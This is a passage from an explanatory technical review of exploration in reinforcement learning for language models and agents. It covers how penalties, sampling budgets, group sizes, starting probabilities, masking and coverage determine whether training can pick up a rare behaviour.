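Without a bonus, the penalised agents stopped falling. They used all 128 steps moving around on familiar, safe tiles. Their choices were still highly random, but they no longer reached anywhere new. Malegaonkar and colleagues report that these agents never reached the goal during training. They call this a sampling failure, since the agents never received the reward and had no success to learn from.

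Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because an agent can avoid every fall. Strictly, that is true only of an agent that knows the path in advance, since one that has to find it will sometimes fall. Even with those falls, searching brings far more reward than staying safe. By the end of training, GatedDeltaNet with the E3B bonus fell about seven times per episode, for a total penalty of 7/128, or about 0.05, and reached the goal in 63 per cent of episodes.

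If we ignore the discount on later rewards, a fall is worth the penalty only if it raises the chance of reaching the goal by more than 1/128, or 0.78 percentage points. An agent that has not yet learned to use what a fall reveals probably gains less than that, so training teaches it to avoid falls before it can learn to benefit from them. In the chain of states that Li and colleagues constructed, moving on similarly looks bad until the policy has learned what to do in later states.

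Both bonuses got the agents searching again. With either one, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet reached the goal in 55 to 60 per cent of episodes, about as often as they did with a bonus and no penalty. The average bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty for E3B but only 0.3 times the penalty for NovelD. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus does not need to exceed the penalty. The averages leave some doubt, because NovelD gives its bonus mainly on first visits, where it may well exceed the penalty.

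A small reward for a safe habit can hinder learning nearly as much as a penalty for a risky one. In another version of the game, with no penalty for falling, the agent earned 0.1/128 whenever it returned to a tile. The five networks with memory then succeeded in only 2 to 7 per cent of episodes without a bonus.

A comparable penalty did little harm in another game, MiniGrid-MemoryS13. The agent sees an object near the start, walks along a corridor and has to choose the matching object at a junction. Each move reduced the reward by 1/845, where 845 is the maximum episode length. Three networks had been choosing at random, with success rates of 0.49 to 0.50, and the penalty left those rates unchanged. The success rates of two others fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and from 0.86 to 0.79, but these drops are small compared with the differences between runs.

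The contrast may arise because an agent that walks to the junction and picks at random already wins half the time in this game. Even 100 moves incur a total penalty of only about 0.12, so an untrained agent has good reason to keep walking. It therefore samples the rewarded behaviour from the start, and the penalty is too small to eliminate it. This explanation is more likely than the one Malegaonkar and colleagues give, that the agent has nowhere to wait without a penalty, because their appendix describes an action that lets it wait without one.

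### A penalty for the wrong format

Penalties for badly formatted answers can cause similar trouble in language models. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten open models on mathematics problems without prior fine-tuning. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For comparison, they also tried giving −1 to any response that broke the formatting rules, for example by not putting the final answer in a box.

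Llama-3.1-8B often broke the formatting rules at first. Under the penalty, its responses quickly became longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Zeng and colleagues explain that the penalty applied to many correct solutions that were in the wrong format.

For example, suppose that in a group of eight answers, six are unboxed, three of them correct, and two are boxed but wrong. The unboxed answers each get a reward of −1 and the boxed ones get 0. Each boxed answer then has an advantage of +1.73, while each unboxed answer has −0.58, including the three correct ones. The update therefore reinforces the faulty reasoning along with the box, and discourages reasoning that solved the problem. Under the standard reward, with a checker that could read unboxed answers, the three correct answers would have had positive advantages.

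This explanation fits Qwen-2.5-7B, the other model in the comparison, less well. It mostly followed the rules from the beginning, so few of its correct answers can have been penalised early on. Its accuracy still fell later in training, and its reasoning became shorter. The experiment is good evidence that a strict format penalty can do harm, but two models are too few to establish whether lost exploration was the main reason in both.

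### When penalties work

The best evidence for penalties comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from correct answers and another only from wrong ones, and they compared these with GRPO, which learns from both. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. The table gives the results in per cent on a standard set of test problems (MATH) and two sets of competition problems.

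| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

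Penalising wrong answers without rewarding correct ones raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO. It also kept pass@256 at or above the starting model's level on all three test sets, while rewarding correct answers alone lowered it on all three. The pass@256 gain on AIME 2025 amounts to only two of the set's 30 problems.

This result is consistent with the booking example, because the Qwen model had good alternatives. It already solved 63 per cent of the MATH problems on a single attempt and nearly all of them at least once in 256 attempts. When a penalty takes probability away from a wrong step, much of it can go to a right one. If the booking assistant had started out guessing 50 per cent of the time, asking 40 per cent and refusing 10 per cent, a single penalised guess with a learning rate of 1 would have raised asking from 40 to 59 per cent. When asking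 started at 0.01 per cent, the same penalty raised it by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

Zhu and colleagues likewise argue that penalties refine what the model already knows and do not introduce entirely new behaviour. Their second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length before answering, and they trained it with that mode switched off. Training on wrong answers brought its accuracy on MATH to 94.0 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent it reached with thinking switched on. The ability was already in the network, and training made it available without the thinking mode. Training on correct answers alone did not do this.

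That difference is puzzling given the constant-shift argument. Learning only from correct answers amounts to scoring correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, while learning only from wrong answers amounts to scoring them 0 and −1. The chances of a right and a wrong answer add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other equally. For the two objectives as Zhu and colleagues define them, this means their exact gradients are identical. The different results must come from factors the exact gradient leaves out, such as the small number of attempts per problem, repeated updates on the same attempts and limits on the size of each change.

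Earlier work on baselines suggests how sampling could produce the difference. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared two baselines that made the updates equally noisy. The policy tended to commit to actions it had already tried when the baseline was lower, and was more likely to move away from them when it was higher. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) cites preliminary evidence that this effect may matter more than noise reduction, the usual reason for using a baseline.

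Scoring failure −1 and success 0 is equivalent to using a high baseline. Rewarding only the sampled correct answers raises their probability at the expense of every alternative, including correct solutions that were not sampled. Penalising only the wrong answers does not favour some correct solutions over others in this way. This probably explains much of the difference in pass@256. If so, penalties help keep several good solutions in the samples, provided the model was already producing them.

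Even under these favourable conditions, Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they trained for hundreds of updates by only penalising wrong answers. A version that also rewarded correct answers, at a tenth of the weight, avoided this decline and reached 76.6 per cent on MATH with one attempt and 96.7 per cent with 256. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen models, which are already unusually strong at mathematics, and Zhu and colleagues leave open how well the method would work on weaker models.

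## How often must a behaviour occur before training picks it up?

The Qwen models already produced good alternatives in a large share of their attempts, while the booking assistant asks a question only once in 10,000 attempts. Between these two frequencies, whether training picks up a behaviour depends on how many attempts the developer can run and how they are grouped, and partly on luck.

### Waiting for the first success

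If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a chance c of seeing at least one success, a developer needs

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

attempts. When p is small, this is roughly 2.3/p for a 90 per cent chance and 3/p for a 95 per cent chance.

| Probability per attempt | Average wait (attempts) | Attempts for a 90% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Chance of a success in a group of 8 |
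|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 22 | 28 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 229 | 298 | 7.7% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 23,000 | 30,000 | 0.08% |

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knapsack RL* that groups of 16 or even 32 answers are too small for hard tasks, such as one with a success probability of 0.01. They had a model write 256 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Groups of eight were typically enough only for problems the model solved between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. In a training run with a related model, the share of groups in which all eight answers failed peaked near 95 per cent during the first 70 updates and was still about 20 per cent after 600.

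A single success also changes little when the behaviour is rare. *Knapsack RL* estimates that an update raises the success probability p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p)², which is largest at p = 1/3 and shrinks towards zero as p does. In the booking example, the probability of asking doubles after about three batches that each contain a question, which halves the average wait for the next question. Learning from rare successes therefore starts slowly and speeds up, if the run lasts long enough and nothing lowers the probability in the meantime.

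Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, analyse a task where this acceleration is easy to follow. A model has to give the product of a string of values, each +1 or −1. Its training text contains many short answers, which state only the result, and a few long ones, which work through the string one value at a time. The model learns to get the long answers right, but its short answers are right only half the time. Suppose each round of reinforcement learning trains the model only on its own correct answers. This keeps all the long answers and half the short ones, so the odds of a long answer double each round. If they start at 1 in 10,000, long answers make up half the total after about 13 rounds.

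Tsilivis and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of long answers in the training text. The proof assumes that this share does not shrink exponentially as the string gets longer. The doubling cannot begin until a long answer appears in the samples. If 1 in 10,000 answers is long, the first round would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of including one.

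### The locked-chest experiment

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured how many successes a training run needs in practice. Their puzzles with the key and the hammer suit this purpose because the right decision is known exactly. The key opens a normal chest on 80 per cent of tries. In the experiments on rare behaviour, 5 per cent of chests have changed, so that only the hammer works. Every failed try produces the same message, "nothing", so a player can't tell bad luck from a changed chest. After k failures with the key, the probability that the chest has changed is

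π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ),

which is 21 per cent after one failure, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three. If the player has one try left, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π). The hammer is the better choice once π exceeds about 0.44, which happens after the second failure.

The models learned the game from nine million written examples of play by two scripted players. One switches to the hammer with probability π(k). The other keeps using the key until it has failed four times, which is too late to help. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied the mix of the two players to set how often the text showed a switch after two failures, using seven rates from 1 in 23 such decisions to 1 in 23,000.

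They then trained the models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a limit of four to seven moves. A standard run had 200 updates of 512 attempts each, or 102,400 in total. There were 210 runs, with ten starting models for each level and group sizes of 4, 16 and 64. The game has nine pairs of obstacles and tools for testing, such as the chest and its key. A run counted as a success, or "take-off", if the model became clearly more likely to switch in more than half of these pairs.

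When the text often showed the switch from the key to the hammer, this training strengthened it, even though the key earns most of the rewards. In models trained only on the first player's games, training raised the hammer's share of the probability after two failures from 56 to 77 per cent. After one failure, when the key is still the better choice, it lowered that share from 22 to 10 per cent. Fewer runs learned the switch as it became rarer in the text: 21 of 30 at 1 in 23 decisions, 10 of 30 at about 1 in 116, and none at the three rarer levels.

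### Counting successful groups

A group of attempts can teach the switch only if at least one attempt uses the hammer at the right moment and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues call this a successful group, and they calculate before training how many a run can expect:

D = Σᵢ r (1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ).

Here qᵢ is the chance that a single attempt at problem i switches after two or three failures and wins, N is the group size, and r is the number of times the run presents each problem. The values of qᵢ come mostly from the probabilities that the starting model gives each action, because plain sampling would almost never find the rarest switches.

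Across 400 runs, this number predicted which ones would take off. The fitted curve is

P(take-off) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D)).

| Expected successful groups | Chance of take-off |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 10% |
| 20 | about 25% |
| 35 | about 50% |
| 80 | about 90% |

At a sampling rate averaging ten successful groups per run, the chance that a run contains none is below 1 in 20,000, yet only about one run in ten learns the switch. Calculating how much sampling is needed for the behaviour to appear once therefore gives only a minimum for learning it. In this game, an even chance of learning the switch took about 35 successful groups.

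The total number of attempts predicted the outcome less well. When the text showed the switch most often, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of either 4 or 16, but only 3 of 10 with groups of 64 and 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Each of these runs made 102,400 attempts, and those with groups of 256 found the hammer about as often as those with groups of 4.

A policy can learn to switch late from only about 1 problem in 40, because only 5 per cent of the chests have changed and only half of the move limits leave time for two failures and then a switch. For the same number of attempts, larger groups cover fewer problems. A run with groups of 256 covers 400 problems, of which about 10 are useful, while a run with groups of 4 covers 25,600, of which about 640 are useful. In the large groups, the successes are concentrated on the same few problems.

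Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues argue that a second success in a group adds little because the group already points towards the hammer. This is not obvious from the update formula, because their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so two successes in a large group push about twice as hard as one. Their optimizer, AdamW, evens out the size of updates and might account for part of the effect, but the number of successful groups was still the better predictor when they replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for counting groups than this explanation is. They varied the training recipe in twelve ways, including the learning rate, the form of GRPO and the size of the model, for a total of 910 runs, counting those with the original recipe. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the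 number of successful attempts or of distinct problems solved.

Repeating problems helped too. With groups of 256, showing the same 400 problems eight times each raised the number of runs that took off from 1 in 10 to all 10. Those runs also made eight times as many attempts, so a second experiment held the number of groups constant and varied only the number of distinct problems. Six of 10 runs took off when the model saw each problem once or 4 times, 8 when it saw each problem 8 times, and all 10 when it saw each problem 32 or 64 times. The formula predicts about 6 in every case because it uses the starting model's chance of success, but that chance grows with practice. After 100 updates, it had risen about sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times and about 2.5-fold on problems it hadn't seen. A repeated problem is therefore more likely than a new one to produce a successful group.

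The formula also predicted the effect of a larger budget. No run with the standard budget had learned the switch when it occurred in 1 in 232 decisions. With four or eight times as many attempts, the formula predicted that 15.1 of 20 runs would learn it, and 15 did. For a switch ten times rarer still, it predicts that half the runs would learn it with about 40 times the standard budget.

This budget works best as one long run. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided the same number of attempts among 1, 2, 4 or 8 separate runs from each of 10 starting models. A single run picked up the behaviour for 9 of the models, while at least one run did so for 7 models with two runs, 5 with four and 3 with eight. Restarting loses the small gains from earlier successes. Continuing a failed run worked in 21 of 30 cases and a fresh run of the same length in 9 of 10, a difference that may be due to chance.

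If the threshold of 35 applied to the booking assistant, a developer using groups of eight would need about 44,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts, for an even chance of teaching it to ask. It may not apply, because it was measured in one synthetic game with a vocabulary of 108 tokens, on models of at most 85 million parameters. The threshold also varies with the training recipe. A lower learning rate or plain gradient descent multiplied it by two to three, and a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model multiplied it by about one and a half. A fit to some of the recipes could predict others within the range tested, but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried OLMo-3, a language model with 7 billion parameters, but it made too many invalid moves to play whole games, so they could not test the threshold on it.

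### All nine rules or none

Few runs learned only part of the skill. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine obstacles, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. Whether the model improved in a particular situation depended on whether the run as a whole learned the skill. How often the run had tried the hammer in that situation barely predicted improvement there.

The 93-point rise on an obstacle where the model had never tried the alternative tool fits this pattern. Each of the nine obstacles, like 30 others in the training text, has a usual tool and another that works if the obstacle has changed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that the network uses one mechanism for all of them, so a success with any obstacle strengthens switching tools on every other. They have not looked inside the models to confirm this. If they are right, the carry-over depends on how similar the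 situations are, and a behaviour that shares little with the other training tasks would be strengthened only by its own successes.

This means that successes on related tasks count. An assistant that learns to ask for a missing time when booking a restaurant may also start asking for a missing date when booking a train, even if it never does so in training. But the same dependence means that, near the threshold, two runs with the same settings can finish at opposite extremes. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is out of reach, and one successful run is weak evidence that the recipe works.

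*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports a similar split in another kind of training, where the model's own assessment of its answers provides the reward. Above a certain number of problems, the model ends up giving the same answer to all of them, and its accuracy falls to chance. Close to that number, some runs collapse and others with identical settings do not, depending only on which attempts the model sampled early on.

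### Changing the starting probability

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues controlled how often a behaviour occurred by writing the whole training text. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, 2026) instead changed the probability of a behaviour in existing models. The behaviour was producing a film quotation, "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". They made one copy of each model more likely to produce it by fine-tuning on examples, a fifth of which were the quotation. They trained a second copy to avoid it and left a third copy unchanged. They then trained all three copies with reinforcement learning, rewarding the exact quotation and reducing the reward if the model added other text. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

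| Model | Probability lowered first | Unchanged | Probability raised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 42.8 → 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00 → 0.00 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 28.75 → 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 14.04 → 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 7.96 → 92.5 |

Every model that began at 8 per cent or more learned the quotation, and none that began at 0.00 per cent did. The largest model failed to learn it at all from its ordinary state but learned it completely once fine-tuning had made the quotation common, so its size did not make up for a low starting probability. A true probability as high as about 0.03 per cent could still produce a result of 0.00 per cent in 10,000 samples.

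The cases in between started slowly. The unchanged Qwen2-7B, at 3.52 per cent, made no visible progress for about 40 updates and then learned quickly. Clay and colleagues say the unchanged Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but their table shows a rise from 0.48 to 10.0 per cent, so it may still have been improving when training stopped.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem, which asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Training rewarded only the correct answer, 117. The copy with the raised probability went from 26.6 to 85.9 per cent correct, the unchanged model went from 3.9 to 10.2 per cent, and the copy with the lowered probability stayed at zero. The starting probability can't fully explain the unchanged model's small gain, because another model began at 3.5 per cent on the quotation and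 reached 99.9 per cent. The tasks and the models both differ, so we can't tell from this comparison what made the mathematics problem harder to learn.

The unchanged model reached 92.2 per cent when Clay and colleagues also rewarded partial success. A second language model checked each answer for five steps of the solution, worth up to 0.6 in total, while a correct final answer still earned 1. They conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. Their results support this for behaviour that began at 4 per cent on the mathematics problem and at 0.5 per cent on the quotation. On the quotation, a reward for similar wording brought Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8 per cent. No model that began at 0.00 per cent learned to produce the target with either kind of reward.

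With partial credit, the copy that had learned to avoid 117 raised its average reward to about 0.6, but its samples never included the right answer. An attempt earned 0.6 for completing all five steps, or for answering 118, a near miss that counts one pair twice, so the model had evidently learned much of the solution.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar threshold in arithmetic story problems set in places such as a zoo or a school. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text used one particular setting, always in simple problems with two operations. Half of the later reinforcement learning used that setting, with problems of up to 20 operations. When the setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the initial text, the models failed to carry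 their skills over to it. At 1 per cent, they improved on even the hardest problems in that setting. These percentages measure shares of the training text, not the probability of a correct attempt, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for the locked chest. The result still shows that a small proportion of simple examples can be enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

### How training makes a rare behaviour rarer

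The calculations so far have mostly used the behaviour's probability at the start of training, but that probability can fall as the model learns other things. In the locked-chest runs where the switch was too rare to learn, the small probability the model gave to the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half during training. The key opens most chests, so most of the groups that taught the model anything made it more likely to use the key.

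Successful groups therefore have to raise the probability of switching faster than all the other groups lower it. In one comparison on new problems, the chance of a winning switch after 100 updates fell to 0.7 times its initial value in runs without repeated problems, but rose to 2.5 times that value in runs that used each problem eight times. This competition may be one reason a run needs dozens of successful groups rather than one or two.

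Something similar happens between problems, since the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Learning to solve some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely, an effect that Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) call negative interference in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. When they trained three models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, the probability of correct solutions written by the starting models fell during training. Average accuracy on the first attempt rose steadily, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts dropped below the starting model's level after about 300 updates.

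A model that comes to favour one good method will use other good methods less, so a lower probability for the old solutions is not in itself a loss. The results with many attempts are better evidence that some problems became harder to solve. Across three models and four test sets, GRPO lowered the share of problems solved with many attempts in 10 of 12 cases. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of science problems called Minerva, first-attempt accuracy rose from 11.6 to 29.4 per cent, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 66.9 to 60.7 per cent.

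Nguyen and colleagues trace part of the decline on Minerva to a change of method. The Qwen models sometimes solve a problem by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, so the models used code less and less, even on Minerva, where it had been more accurate. A behaviour can therefore disappear because it works less well in training, even if it would work better later.

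They argue that most of the learning signal comes from problems the model already solves often, so the model keeps improving on those at the expense of the rest. To test this, they trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting the starting model's behaviour. On Minerva, the 7-billion-parameter model then solved 71.7 per cent of problems within 256 attempts, more than it had at the start, with a first-attempt accuracy of 30.4 per cent. This supports their argument, but they changed the choice of problems and added the penalty together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

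Even a behaviour that a policy uses all the time can stop appearing in its samples. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studies a policy that learns to bid in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The only competitor always bids 5. Any bid above 5 wins, and lower winning bids bring more profit, so the best bid is just above 5. A bid slightly below 5 loses the auction and costs nothing.

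The policy drew its bids from a normal distribution that began with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At first it won every auction and correctly learned to bid less. But an update can push the mean below the 5 needed to win. With the same spread, about 2.3 per cent of bids still win at a mean of 4, but only about 1 in 32,000 win at a mean of 3. Each update used 250 bids, so at a mean of 3 the policy would sample a winning bid that could correct it only about once in 126 updates. Without a baseline, it would learn nothing from the updates in between.

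Kumar and colleagues ran each setting three times. With plain REINFORCE at the lowest learning rate they tried, all three runs improved briefly and then fell to almost zero reward. A version with a critic improved substantially at one learning rate, but all three runs then collapsed and stayed near zero for the rest of training. Adding a baseline to REINFORCE did not prevent the collapse at the lowest rate. A baseline can make losing bids less likely while winning bids still appear in the samples, but it gives no consistent direction for recovery once the winning bids disappear.

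Limiting the size of each update worked better. With this limit, REINFORCE kept a high reward in every run of that experiment, but some runs with a critic still collapsed. Kumar and colleagues examined one such critic shortly before a collapse. In the situation they tested, bidding just above 5 was worth about 15 and bidding just below it about 10, including rewards from later auctions. The critic's estimates were about −5 and 0, which ranked the losing bid higher. Smaller updates can slow the harm from such an error, but they still move the policy in the wrong direction. These results come from very small networks in one simulated auction, and Kumar and colleagues leave open how often the same collapse occurs in other tasks with a sharp boundary between reward and no reward.

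## When is the gap absolute?

At a mean of 3, the auction policy still drew a winning bid about once in 32,000 tries, so a large enough batch would have included one. If the auction software had refused every bid above 5, no batch of any size would have contained a winning bid. The reward would stay flat in both cases, but more sampling helps only if the probability of drawing one is above zero.

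### Exact zero

Softmax gives every action a positive probability, because exp θ(a) is positive for any finite θ(a), so every sequence of actions has a positive probability too. A computer may round a very small probability to zero, because a standard 32-bit floating-point number can't represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵. But an exact zero usually comes from the software around the network.

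| Source of the zero | What happens | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mask or missing tool | The software never offers the action | Adding the action |
| Top-k or top-p sampling | The sampler discards unlikely tokens | Sampling from all tokens |
| Length limit | The attempt ends before the behaviour can finish | A higher limit |
| Output filter | Software replaces the behaviour before scoring | A narrower filter |
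| Deterministic policy | The policy always takes the same action in the same situation | Random sampling |

To mask an action, the software sets its score to minus infinity before applying the softmax, which makes π(a) exactly zero. The expected gradient for that score, π(a)(r(a) − J), is then zero too, so even computing it exactly would not help. If an assistant can only call a tool that books a table or one that declines the request, it can't learn to ask a question, however many attempts it makes.

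Sampling cut-offs are easier to overlook, because developers often set them to improve the quality of the text. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose each of the booking assistant's three behaviours begins with its own token. With p set to 0.95, the sampler keeps guessing and refusing, which together have a probability of 0.9999, and drops asking. The network still gives asking a probability of 1 in 10,000, but asking is never sampled, so the reward for it can't raise that probability. The sampler would include asking only if its probability rose 500-fold, to 5 per cent.

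A real assistant can begin a question in many ways, and a word like "Certainly" might lead to either a guess or a question. A cut-off therefore removes questions entirely only if it blocks every way of reaching one.

Lowering the temperature has a milder effect. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.7, the chance of asking falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 465,000. At zero, the assistant always picks the most probable option, so all eight attempts in a group are the same and every advantage is zero.

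In the locked-chest game, the shorter move limits make the chance of winning after a late switch exactly zero, because they leave too little time to win. A filter can also block the reward. If it replaces every question the assistant asks with a standard apology, the assistant may ask often and still never earn the reward for asking.

### Tiny probabilities in long tasks

A positive probability is effectively zero when the behaviour is very unlikely to appear within the available budget. For example, a behaviour with a probability of one in ten million per attempt has a 1 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts.

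Long tasks reach this point quickly because the probabilities of their steps multiply. The usual illustration is the combination lock. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a set of lecture notes, an agent starts at one end of a chain of states. The right action moves it one step along, and any other ends the attempt. The agent earns a reward only for taking the right action in the last state. If each of N steps offers k actions and only one is right, an agent that acts at random succeeds with probability k^(−N), which is 10⁻²⁰ for ten actions and 20 steps. At a billion attempts per second, the first success would take about 3,200 years on average.

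Until the first success, the agent gets no information about which actions are right. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) explains that, in a similar chain with two actions, undirected exploration therefore remains uniformly random, and the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the chain's length. In the chain used in *Curious Explorer* (2021), one of four actions moves the agent forward and the others move it back. Sampled gradient estimates are zero there because random exploration almost never reaches the reward. The paper rates a five-step chain as very easy and a 20-step chain as hard.

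Researchers have built harder locks to test exploration algorithms. The lock in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has ten actions and 100 steps, so random play succeeds with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. *PC-PG* (2020) adds a misleading reward. Each right action brings a small penalty, while a wrong one leads to a dead end with no penalty. An agent that follows these immediate rewards learns to reach a dead end quickly, much as the penalised MysteryPath agents learned to stay on safe tiles.

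A language model does far better than random choice at most steps. The table shows how the chance of getting every step right depends on the chance of getting each one right.

| Chance per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 0.9 | 12% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% |

A long answer is therefore not necessarily improbable. If 999 of its 1,000 tokens are nearly certain and one has a probability of 0.0001, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.0001. An answer becomes far less probable when the model gives many of its tokens only a moderate or low probability.

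### The cost of low coverage

Coverage describes how much probability the starting model gives to good attempts. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by comparing the starting model with the policy that training should ideally reach. In their setting, training maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best policy for this objective is

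π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is a prompt, y is a response, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two policies over all prompts and responses:

C = max π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x).

Foster and colleagues describe it informally as the number of responses one must draw from the starting model before a high reward appears by chance.

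The coefficient depends on β as well as on the starting model. In the booking example, where asking earns 1 and starts at 0.0001, it takes these values:

| β | Chance of asking under the best policy | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5% | about 146 |
| 0.1 | 69% | about 6,900 |
| 0.05 | 99.998% | about 10,000 |

With β at 0.2, the coefficient is small because the penalty is so strong that even the best policy rarely asks. In the extreme case, π₀ gives a response zero probability, and π* does too, however high the response's reward. A low coefficient therefore doesn't guarantee that the starting model covers the behaviour the developer wants.

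Foster and colleagues ask how many responses any algorithm must draw, and how many rewards it must look up, when coverage is poor. The algorithm can draw responses from the starting model or from any trained version of that model, and it receives d numerical features with each response. The trained versions are linear softmax policies, which reweight the starting model's responses according to a weighted sum of these features.

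Their theorem applies to any algorithm that works on every problem of this kind with up to Y possible responses and a coverage coefficient of up to C. It assumes that rewards differ by at most 1 and that the vector of weights has a length of at most 1. Even to come within a quarter of the best score three times out of four, the algorithm must either look up at least Y/8 rewards or draw a number of responses at least proportional to

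min { C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) }.

Looking up an eighth of all possible responses is infeasible when there are 10⁵⁰⁰ of them. With β = 0.05 and 8,000 features, both exponential terms are about 22,000, so a coverage coefficient of 10,000 would set the limit.

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response. The starting model gives a useless response almost every time and the hidden one with probability about 1/C. This probability is never below e^(−1/(2β)), which gives the second term. Only the hidden response earns a reward, and its features point in a random direction unknown to the algorithm. The other responses have features of zero, so the algorithm learns nothing about that direction by drawing them.

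The algorithm could guess responses and look up their rewards, but this takes a number of lookups proportional to Y. It could draw about C responses from the starting model. Or it could try trained versions of the model, hoping one favours the hidden response. A trained version favours it enough to help only if its weights point close enough to the unknown direction, and a random direction in d dimensions does so with probability at most e^(−β²d/2).

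Foster and colleagues prove this by comparing the algorithm with a copy that always gets the useless response and a reward of zero. The copy's final policy can't depend on which response is hidden, so it usually gives that response little probability. If the real algorithm draws too few responses, it will probably get the same responses and rewards as the copy and do no better.

An algorithm can look up fewer rewards even though it can't avoid drawing responses. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm draws many responses from the starting model, but at first it looks up a reward only when a response's features differ enough from those it has already collected. The number of draws still depends on coverage, but the number of lookups doesn't. This could save a lot of money if a human expert has to grade each response, but the model still has to produce the hidden response before anyone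 can grade it.

Coverage can also be much better for single tokens than for whole responses. If the base policy gives two tokens equal probability at each step and the best policy always picks the right one, the ratio between their probabilities is 2 for each token but 2^N for a response of N tokens. Foster and colleagues give another algorithm, which needs an amount of computation that depends on the ratio per token. It samples next tokens from chosen points inside partial responses and learns the last tokens first. The guarantee also assumes that the best policy has the same linear form at every token.

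### What outcome rewards can reach

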